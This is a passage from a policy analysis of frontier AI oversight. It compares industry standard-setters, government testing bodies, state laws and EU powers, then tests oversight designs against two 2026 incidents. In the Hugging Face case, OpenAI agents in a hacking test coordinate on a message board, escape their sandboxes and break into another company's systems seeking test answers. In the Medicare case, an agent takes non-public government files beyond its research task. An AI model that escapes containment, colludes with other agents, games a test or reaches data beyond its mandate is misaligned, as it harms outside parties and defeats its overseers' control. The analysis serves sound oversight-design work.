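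This division puts the industry's money where it can do the least harm. A computer is equally useful to a strict evaluator and a lenient one, but the wording of a standard can determine whether a model passes. The division is also affordable, since fifty specialists at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, and METR recently raised pledges of more than three times that. Computing power is the expensive part, and the companies have it. However, people who write standards also need to know what goes wrong inside the laboratories, and separate funding won't give them that information.

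### Arguments for and against

Supporters can point out that nobody else is acting quickly. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint from Axios, notes that 11 weeks after Dario Amodei first called for a slower pace in September, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Three companies can agree on a standard and start using it without waiting for Congress. They also employ many of the people who know how the newest models fail.

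Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that a private standard-setter has a political advantage. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the head of almost any federal regulator, but not the head of a private standard-setter. Gadinis's model is accounting. In 1973, professional bodies founded an international committee on accounting standards, which ran like a club for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. From 2001, its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew their salaries from a foundation that they did not control. In 2009, a group of public regulators gained a veto over appointments, but not over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

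This is a good design for SAFA to copy. But the club reformed because a public regulator refused to accept its work, and SAFA's founders plan to start without one. Gadinis's argument therefore supports keeping politicians out of individual standards more strongly than it supports leaving government out altogether.

Critics of self-regulation worry first about weak standards. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and observes that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. If all three founders have to agree, the least willing one can decide how strict the standards are. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a public regulator whose standards could never fall below a level it had already set. An industry body could guard against weak standards by adopting the same rule, although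 it would need a way to drop tests that proved useless.

Other critics fear that the standards will be too hard for anyone else to meet. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accuses the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made a similar objection to Amodei's plan for legislation, arguing that only large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance. If tests and audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 per cent of it on them, while a company with $50 million would spend 40 per cent.

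Hassabis would avoid much of this problem by exempting models below the frontier. But the founders would decide where the frontier begins, and could move it to cover a competitor's models. Outsiders need seats on the body that sets the threshold, even if they are exempt from the tests. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* raises the opposite problem, that Chinese developers have no clear reason to obey an American body.

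### How SAFA compares with INPO

AI companies share some of the harm from each other's failures. In June 2026 the American government froze Anthropic's most powerful models with an export order. OpenAI then agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid the same treatment. If one company's model caused a disaster that killed people, the others would probably face much harsher restrictions.

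But AI customers can change suppliers far more easily than a household can change its power station. Suppose a rival's accident would cost an AI company $10 billion in new restrictions but bring it $8 billion of the rival's business. The company would lose only $2 billion on balance, so joint inspections that cut the chance of an accident by one percentage point would be worth $20 million to it instead of $100 million. AI companies have no shared insurer or compulsory contribution like those of the nuclear industry, but they could agree to pay part of the damage from any member's accident. This would raise *R* without a new law.

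SAFA's founders also compete on safety, and at least one does so deliberately. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic set out to make AI companies compete on safety. He has since explained that when new employees turn down other companies and tell them they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies usually become more interested in that practice. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the effects are usually good, but worries that applicants may praise a practice just to get a job.

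Competition of this kind can improve the practices that recruits and customers notice, but it can also discourage a company from admitting failures or sharing its best safety methods with rivals. INPO's grades are useful partly because companies cannot advertise them. Publishing SAFA's findings might make members less frank, but keeping them secret would leave the public relying on companies that already have reasons to protect each other. SAFA could publish its findings about models while keeping staff interviews confidential.

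Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to delay their products may be breaking it, even if their reasons are good. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei thinks governments may need to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. SAFA could probably write an incident reporting form without an exemption, but it would need much more legal protection to coordinate the kind of slowdown that Hassabis described.

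SAFA's greatest weakness is that it would lack INPO's greatest strength, the backing of a regulator. The June order shows that the government can stop a model, but companies can't predict when it will do so or what would satisfy it. The NRC, by contrast, watched the plants every day and had rules that INPO's members already had to obey. Amodei himself now argues that only a law can ensure that every developer complies. A private body can expel a member that rejects its findings, but without a law the expelled company could go on selling its models.

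CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines the White House has set under the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. SAFA may not exist by either date, so the companies will probably choose their first auditors before it can certify any.

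## Oversight of frontier AI by governments

The planned industry body for frontier AI would start without the backing of a public regulator. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Australia have all set up or announced public bodies to oversee frontier AI. As of December 2026, only the EU's body has a standing legal power to take a model off the market. The others can test models, advise developers, collect reports or fine companies for failing to disclose information, and the Australian regulator is still only planned.

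### The American testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models for the American government. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Developers give it their models voluntarily, and it can't delay a release if the results are bad.

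CAISSI still does useful technical work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either good or harmful purposes. Scale AI developed the test with CAISSI and tried it on about 30 frontier models. The models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. The questions are secret, so developers can't train their models to pass. But Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025, so the government wrote this test with a company partly owned by a developer whose models the government may want to test.

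CAISSI has little money. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That would pay for 25 specialists at $400,000 each, with nothing left for computers. METR raised pledges worth seven times CAISSI's annual budget in six months.

The centre also lacks a permanent director. The government dismissed one in April after only days, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration planned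 to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

Supporters of the change argue that being close to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. This fear is more serious now that the centre has stopped publishing. A body that can't stop a release influences a developer mainly by telling other people what it found, and CAISSI's readers are now mostly the developer and the White House.

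### Review before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave part of the job of assessing models to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. The NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create any compulsory licence or permit for new models.

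An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over worries that the order would make American companies less competitive. Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

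The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes having research centres that already do secret work for the Pentagon check the assessments. These centres don't depend on developers for money, and the agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is sensible, and it would not require publishing anything useful to an attacker.

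It would leave two other gaps. The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that deceives its users or helps create a disease could fall below it. The 30-day period also comes too late to cover the developer's own early use of the model.

NIST, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency addressed the earlier stages in October, though only with advice. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) summarises their ten recommended practices for developers training or testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The practices include assessing the risks before a training run and building ways to shut an agent down quickly. The agencies also defined a near miss and a *control incident*, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. These definitions could help a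 future regulator, because a law that requires companies to report incidents has to define what counts as one.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy, the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). Four officials lead it:

- *Jay Clayton*, the chairman, is the director of national intelligence, and used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).
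- *Andrew Ferguson* chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).
- *Emil Michael* is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive.
- *Scott Kupor* runs the government's personnel office. He was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, as Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* notes.

They have worked mainly in law, business and investment. They can hire technical advisers, but like the Japanese regulators before Fukushima, they may struggle to judge advice that comes mostly from the industry. Clayton is also director of national intelligence, and so oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. This gives the official in charge of keeping America ahead some authority over the agency that judges the most capable models. Ferguson's FTC can sue AI companies for deceiving customers, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* the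 president can dismiss him at will.

The wider membership includes Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Sacks as outside participants. The planners of the industry's standards body have considered Rice for a post there. If she took it, she would advise the government on how far to trust a body she helped to run.

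Trump gave the task force two jobs, to keep the American lead in AI and to protect the public's interests. Holmström and Milgrom's multitask argument predicts that the lead will get more effort, because anyone can track it month to month in published test scores. Clayton denies that the two jobs conflict. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street Journal*, because being first would make the government better able to deal with the dangers (AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026)). That could be true if the leader gives up some of its lead to work on safety. But somebody has to decide when the lead is long enough to do that, and people whose job is to keep the lead will seldom decide that it is.

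The task force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that it will cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of excessive regulation. It may also consider whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards. Officials expect the industry to keep doing most of the risk management. The task force can't stop a model, but its work could pass to a permanent agency. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complains that it has no lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

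### The White House accord

Six companies signed a one-page accord with Trump on 29 September: Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It contains four promises, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 3 December officials and the companies agreed dates for them, which CNA lists:

- *Internal controls* will monitor models during training and use. The companies will announce a process for these by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027.
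- *An internal team* will check that the controls work. Each company will form one by 31 December.
- *An external auditor* will check the controls independently. Each company will hire one by the same date.
- *An independent committee of the board* will receive the team's and the auditor's reports. Each company will "aim" to have its committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

The accord's first promise covers training, so it applies earlier than the NSA's review. An auditor who checked the controls during training could find a problem before any customer used the model.

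The accord's weaknesses mostly concern who chooses the people that check each company. It provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing (Business Standard's *US AI accord*), so each company can choose its own auditor, as banks chose their credit-rating agencies before 2008. The board committees will also differ in strength. OpenAI's foundation already has a safety committee with the right to halt releases, while Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace any Meta director.

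Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and AP reports that his administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies comply. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

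### Why the administration does not want a regulator

Trump argues that slowing down could give Chinese companies an advantage, and that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI. In the June order he credited America's lead partly to its refusal to burden the industry with regulation. When the White House presented the accord, Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

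The argument about China has some force, especially against a rule that delays every model. It is weaker against a power that a regulator would use rarely. If a regulator held back one release in 20 for 60 days, the average delay would be

60 ÷ 20 = 3 days.

The average slightly understates the effect of delays on the lead, because the model held back might well be the most advanced one. But a lead that an occasional two-month delay could eliminate would already be small.

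Law enforcement works well against criminals but is poorly suited to control incidents. The agencies define these as incidents in which an agent does something nobody instructed it to do, so prosecutors may have no offender to charge. Clayton has pointed to the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models for managing risk through dialogue, but unlike the Super Intelligence Force, both can also penalise a firm when dialogue fails.

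### State laws

American states have gone further than the federal government. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased models. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The office can't forbid internal use.

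New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also creates an AI oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing the act, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban.

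The fines are small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York. In the earlier example, a month's head start was worth $300 million to a developer. A developer would not give that up to avoid a $1 million fine, but it might to avoid the publicity.

Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. California has considered two ways of deciding who may carry out such checks. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. In autumn 2026 California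 enacted laws that, according to Crowell & Moring, create a process for validating AI auditors.

Congress may override some state AI laws. In June members of both parties released a draft law that would create a federal framework and temporarily displace certain state laws, according to Pillsbury (2026). The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. Developers would find a single national rule simpler to follow, but if Congress removed the state laws before its own framework was working, even the incident reports might stop.

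### Regulatory markets

SB 813 resembles a proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI and would take too long to write them. In a *regulatory market*, the government instead decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents. It then licenses private regulators that show they can achieve those outcomes. Every developer has to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but may choose which one. The government audits the private regulators and can withdraw their licences.

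Competition is supposed to reward whoever finds a cheaper or more reliable way to reach the required outcome. It could also reward whoever is easiest to please. Suppose that a licence is worth *V* to a private regulator, that leniency would bring in extra business worth *L* a year, and that the government has a chance *q* each year of noticing the leniency and withdrawing the licence. Strictness pays when

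*q* × *V* > *L*.

If a regulator's licence is worth $200 million and leniency would bring in $20 million, the government needs a better than 10 per cent chance of detecting leniency to deter it. That is feasible where accidents are common, because a lenient regulator's clients would soon have more of them. But a regulator of frontier AI could go for years without a catastrophe whether it was lenient or strict. The government would have to test some of the models itself, and CAISI could not test many on $10 million a year.

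Europe's experience with medical devices is a warning about private certification. Manufacturers there choose among private certifiers approved by governments. One of these, TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants that was secretly using cheap industrial silicone. TÜV announced its visits in advance, so PIP could hide the material. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. PIP had deceived TÜV, as TÜV maintained, but certifiers ought to expect that some clients will try to deceive them.

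None of the state measures creates a full regulatory market. The original version of SB 813 provided for private regulators approved by government, but developers did not have to use them. AB 1405 covered who may audit but not what result an audit should secure. Illinois makes audits compulsory. A state would come much closer to what Hadfield and Clark proposed if it required every large developer to pass an audit by an approved auditor and retested a sample of the models itself.

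### The European AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which appoints the office's head and staff. A panel of independent experts, whom the Commission also selects, can alert the office to a dangerous model. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will.

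The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office, in several steps:

1. It can demand documents and other information from the developer.
2. If these are not enough, or if the expert panel has raised an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code.
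3. It can require the developer to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed.
4. It can restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled.
5. It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion. A developer with $300 million to gain from releasing a month early would then be deterred by any chance of the maximum fine above

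$300 million ÷ $1.5 billion = 20%.

These powers are much stronger than any American body has by statute over frontier models, but they are not a licensing system. A developer can release a model in Europe without the office's approval, so the office has to find any problem and produce the evidence. The act also largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. One of its explanatory recitals suggests that a model used purely for internal processes can also fall outside the rules if it isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect people's rights. An American company could therefore run a dangerous model internally for months without the office having a clear right to stop it.

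The AI Office also promotes AI. Some of its staff supervise developers, while others support European AI research and encourage companies to adopt the technology. This conflict of interest is less troubling than the old one in offshore oil, because European officials gain little from the sales of the largest AI developers, which are American. The conflict would be sharper if the office had to restrict a leading European model. The Commission could reduce it by giving the enforcement staff a separate head.

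### Britain and Australia

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and studies how to control them. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers also want AI companies to invest in Britain. Its budget of very roughly $80 million a year lets it employ many more specialists than its American counterpart, CAISI, which helps it notice dangers. Companies have a reason to listen to it because it may find a flaw before an attacker does. But it has no legal power to delay a release, and its access depends on agreement, so a developer that disliked its questions could stop answering them.

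Australia plans to separate testing from enforcement. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would make safety rules compulsory for frontier AI companies operating there, after a review of an incident in which OpenAI's agents got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a new regulator would enforce the rules and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. They would also have to publish their safety frameworks and adapt to new standards.

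This division gives the regulator experts to consult without making the institute's testers responsible for penalties. Developers may speak more frankly to testers who don't also set fines, but they will be less frank if every finding goes straight to the regulator. A parliamentary committee therefore recommended limiting how officials could later use information that companies disclose voluntarily. The government has agreed to explore this.

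Australia's announcement included no draft law, starting date or definition of a frontier AI company, and left open whether the regulator could block a release. Since the leading developers are based elsewhere, Australia would have to rely mainly on threatening to close its market, as foreign aviation authorities closed their airspace to the 737 MAX. The closures worked partly because authorities in several large markets acted within days of each other. Other governments have so far coordinated on AI mainly through promises. BetaKit reports that Canada, France and four other countries signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, and nobody has settled how to enforce the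 agreement.

### Where a public body can refuse

The American government can also freeze AI models with an export order, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026, but it issued that order after the models' release and under a law designed for trade. Since 2023, China has required a security assessment before the launch of public AI services that might sway opinion, largely to control their political content.

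The widest gap in the four governments' arrangements is before release. A modest remedy would be to require developers to notify a public tester of a new frontier model and wait a week before their staff first use it, unless the tester lets them start sooner. The tester could extend the wait only by giving written reasons. It would need enough staff to read the evidence in a week. Britain may have such a tester, but the United States does not.

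In the table, "production" means making and securing the model's files, and each entry begins with whether the body can refuse to let work go ahead.

| Body | Design | Production | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | No, gives advice | No, gives advice | No, gives advice | No, tests by agreement |
| NSA, under the June order | No, classifies models if developers ask | No | No | No, up to 30 days' voluntary access |
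| Super Intelligence Force (US) | No, reports to the president | No | No | No |
| US export orders | No precedent | No precedent | No precedent | Yes, case by case |
| California and New York (from 2027) | No, require a safety plan | No, the plan covers security | No, California receives risk summaries | No, can fine for missing disclosures |
| EU AI Office | No, receives notice of large training runs | No, can require better protection of models on the market | No clear power | Yes, can restrict or recall a model in the EU |
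| AI Security Institute (UK) | No, tests by agreement | No, gives advice | No, tests by agreement | No, tests by agreement |
| Australia's planned regulator | Undecided | Undecided, security controls compulsory | Undecided | Undecided |

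## Testing the designs on the incidents of 2026

One way to judge an oversight design is to take a real incident, mark each moment when somebody could have stopped the work or warned others, and ask four questions about it:

1. Who knew of the danger?
2. Who could stop the work?
3. What would stopping have cost them?
4. Whom did they have to tell?

The answers help to separate different kinds of failure. If the people with authority never heard of the danger, replacing them would have made little difference. If they knew and carried on because stopping was expensive, the problem is more likely to be who was chosen as members. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 are documented well enough to try making this distinction.

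### The breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI used only internally and did not intend to release caused most of the trouble, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI's technical report shows that its staff had earlier chances to intervene.

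| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Testing continued |
| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious network activity to the hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of a software service the agents shared | They took the service offline and rebuilt it with new protections |
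| 7 July | The leaders handling incidents had not grasped what the message board meant | Hacking tests resumed |
| 19–20 July | An alert led investigators to evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly said its models had carried out the attack.

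OpenAI took days to shut down the models after deciding to stop them. Its staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work using the research model's family, and on 25 July the company halted training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July staff found another version still running and shut it down. A regulator who ordered a halt on 20 July would therefore have needed a reliable list of every copy in use. Later in the year OpenAI briefly paused the training of its most capable systems.

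On the third question, halting the test on 27 June would have delayed some research, but no customer was waiting for the research model. The on-call staff probably misjudged the danger. It may also have been unclear who could overrule them, as OpenAI has since promised to settle who has the authority to pause work after such an incident.

It is easy to be too hard on them in hindsight. Suppose that only one alert in 200 like theirs comes before a serious breach, and that each halt costs $50,000. Halting every time would cost

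200 × $50,000 = $10 million

for each breach prevented. That may be worth paying, but it isn't obviously so to someone handling the 150th alert. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then the responders had found a compromised service.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on 26 August. Two of them worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, and they spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They wrote that the company had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. In a summary the next day, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents had used the message board over 7–13 July, the period that OpenAI had defined as in scope. In the full report, the scope starts on 26 June, but the events of May came before either start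 date.

The investigators also studied the agents rather than the managers. OpenAI published an account of its staff's decisions the same day, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on it. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but it was describing its own mistakes. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, and admits these could take weeks or months. They should cover the people as well as the agents, as air accident investigations do.

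### The Medicare portal

The second incident began earlier but came to light later. At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public files as well as public ones. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of messages released to parliament:

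| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw in the portal | 88 |
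| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute have heard | 92 |

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the access in June, so nobody decided to let it continue. The company found it after the Hugging Face breach, when it began searching the records of billions of test and training runs. Without that breach, the Medicare incident might have stayed hidden.

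The important decision was when to tell Australia. OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It needed some time for this but could have sent a short warning first. The flaw was still there when Services Australia tested for it in September, so for at least 29 days OpenAI had a record of a weakness in a government server that the server's owner didn't know about.

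Giving notice would also have been embarrassing so soon after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a week before it sent the email. Nobody has shown that the release affected the timing, but an overseer should have been able to ask whether it did.

The Australian government was also slow. OpenAI wrote to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. The message sat there for almost 36 hours and took nine days to reach the national officials responsible for cyber and AI safety. The harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records. Ministers described the agent's contact with three other websites as normal, but the later documents indicate that it had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of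 them.

The *Terms of Reference* issued by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet on 24 September asked a rapid review to consider reporting duties, the government's own arrangements and whether existing penalties were adequate. The department led the review, and Services Australia, the agency that had overlooked the email, took part in it. The reviewers needed the agency's evidence, but it would have been better for the agency to give that evidence as a witness than to help conduct the review.

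On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), it did not release the findings, so the public can't tell how far the reviewers blamed the government's own delay. Piper Alderman explains that the government will consider requiring reports, by a deadline, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents, as well as criminal penalties for serious misconduct.

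OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a reporting duty; disclosure is currently at their discretion (Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*). The government has also ordered a survey of its systems by March 2027 to find weaknesses that agents could exploit (iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*). The survey is useful because the portal was an old system and the next intruder may not belong to a company that discloses the breach.

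### Four designs on the same dates

Nobody tried the following designs on either incident, so all the verdicts are inferences. They assume that each body already existed in May 2026 and had a right to the information listed.

| Design | Earliest useful action on Hugging Face | Earliest useful action on Medicare | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board committee | 5 July: keep the tests stopped | 12 August: order an immediate warning | Automatic notice of any escape from a sandbox |
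| Industry body with auditors | 26 May, if auditors were visiting | 12 August: require a warning by a fixed deadline | Security records and interviews with responders |
| Public regulator with resident staff | 26 May: ask for a halt; 27 June: order one | 12 August: warn Australia directly | The same alerts and reports that OpenAI's staff received |
| Two-key rule | 26 May, if an escape cancelled the approval | Before 19 June, but only if the rule covered routine research | A clear definition of an escape |

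*The board committee.* OpenAI has a safety committee that can halt releases, but this case did not involve a release. Suppose a rule had required managers to report the compromise of 5 July to the committee's chairman and get the committee's consent before resuming. The managers would probably have described a broken software service that engineers had repaired, because they had not understood the message board. Given that description, a committee of part-time directors could reasonably have consented. The Medicare decision would have been easier for the committee, since anyone could see that the owner of an insecure server should know about it.

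*The industry body.* If auditors spent one week in every 91 days at the company, at a random time, the chance that their visit overlapped with the 42 days from 26 May to 6 July would be

(7 + 42 − 1) ÷ 91 ≈ 53%.

Auditors on site would also have had to look at the right records. One who was checking documents for a coming release could have missed the incident entirely. An industry body could help more by making its members report escapes to one another, so that other laboratories could check their own sandboxes. But its members might prefer a narrow definition of a reportable escape, since Anthropic's models had also got into other organisations' systems. If OpenAI had refused to stop the test, the body could have expelled the company but not shut the test down.

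Under a public regulator, a resident inspector who saw the alert of 27 June would have had two weeks to act before the breach. The inspector could have called in colleagues who had no part in the test and did not need its results. But OpenAI's responders, who knew the system well, saw the same alert and thought the test could continue. The inspector might have deferred to them, and under a single authority nobody else would have had the right to stop the test. In the Medicare incident, an American regulator could have phoned its Australian counterpart in August. But it might have preferred to wait if its ministers also wanted American companies to win the AI race.

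The two-key rule would require both the company and the regulator to approve hacking tests. The regulator would probably have approved these tests in the spring, because the flaws that the agents later exploited were unknown. The rule becomes useful if an escape cancels the approval, so that testing stops until both sign again. Under the other three designs, the tests resume unless somebody intervenes, which people in a busy company often fail to do.

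Even requiring a second signature could have failed on 7 July. OpenAI had closed the weaknesses it knew about, so a regulator who asked only whether the repair was complete might have signed. The agents then found another way out. The regulator would have done better to ask why agents given separate tasks were working together to escape, and whether they would try again.

OpenAI has adopted part of this approach without a regulator. It now expects staff who receive one of the most serious alerts to pause the work if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company is also developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI's engineers improved the monitoring after they knew what to look for.

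The two-key rule performs worst on the Medicare incident. The agent's task was to look up public statistics, and no regulator could approve every such task in advance. Requiring two signatures would also not speed up a warning afterwards.

### Where composition matters

Replacing every member of OpenAI's board committee with a critic of the company would not have changed the decision on 27 June, because on-call staff made it. The committee first needed the right to be told about escapes. The stage that oversight covers matters just as much, since a body that reviewed models only before release would never have examined the research model. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that June, but testing a finished model is different from inspecting the place where its developer runs other tests.

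Reporting deadlines might have helped, provided the law counted an escape without injuries as a reportable incident. California's usual 15-day limit, counted from 27 June, would have expired on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. New York's 72-hour limit, which was not yet in force, would have expired on 30 June, leaving a regulator eleven days to ask questions before the breach.

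By 7 July the choice of responders could have made a difference, mainly because of their expertise. Those who responded understood network security, but the message board might have alarmed someone who studied how models cooperate or cheat more than it alarmed them. OpenAI accepts that such incidents don't fit neatly into its old categories of safety and security, and it plans to specify which teams must join the response.

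Conflicting interests matter most between 12 August and 10 September. OpenAI's managers had more reason to delay bad news than a director or regulator with no stake in the company's reputation would have had. A fixed deadline could limit delay about as well, without relying on anyone's independence. If the law had required a first warning within 72 hours, Australia would have heard by 15 August. The board's composition would still affect borderline cases, in which somebody has to decide whether an event is serious enough to report.

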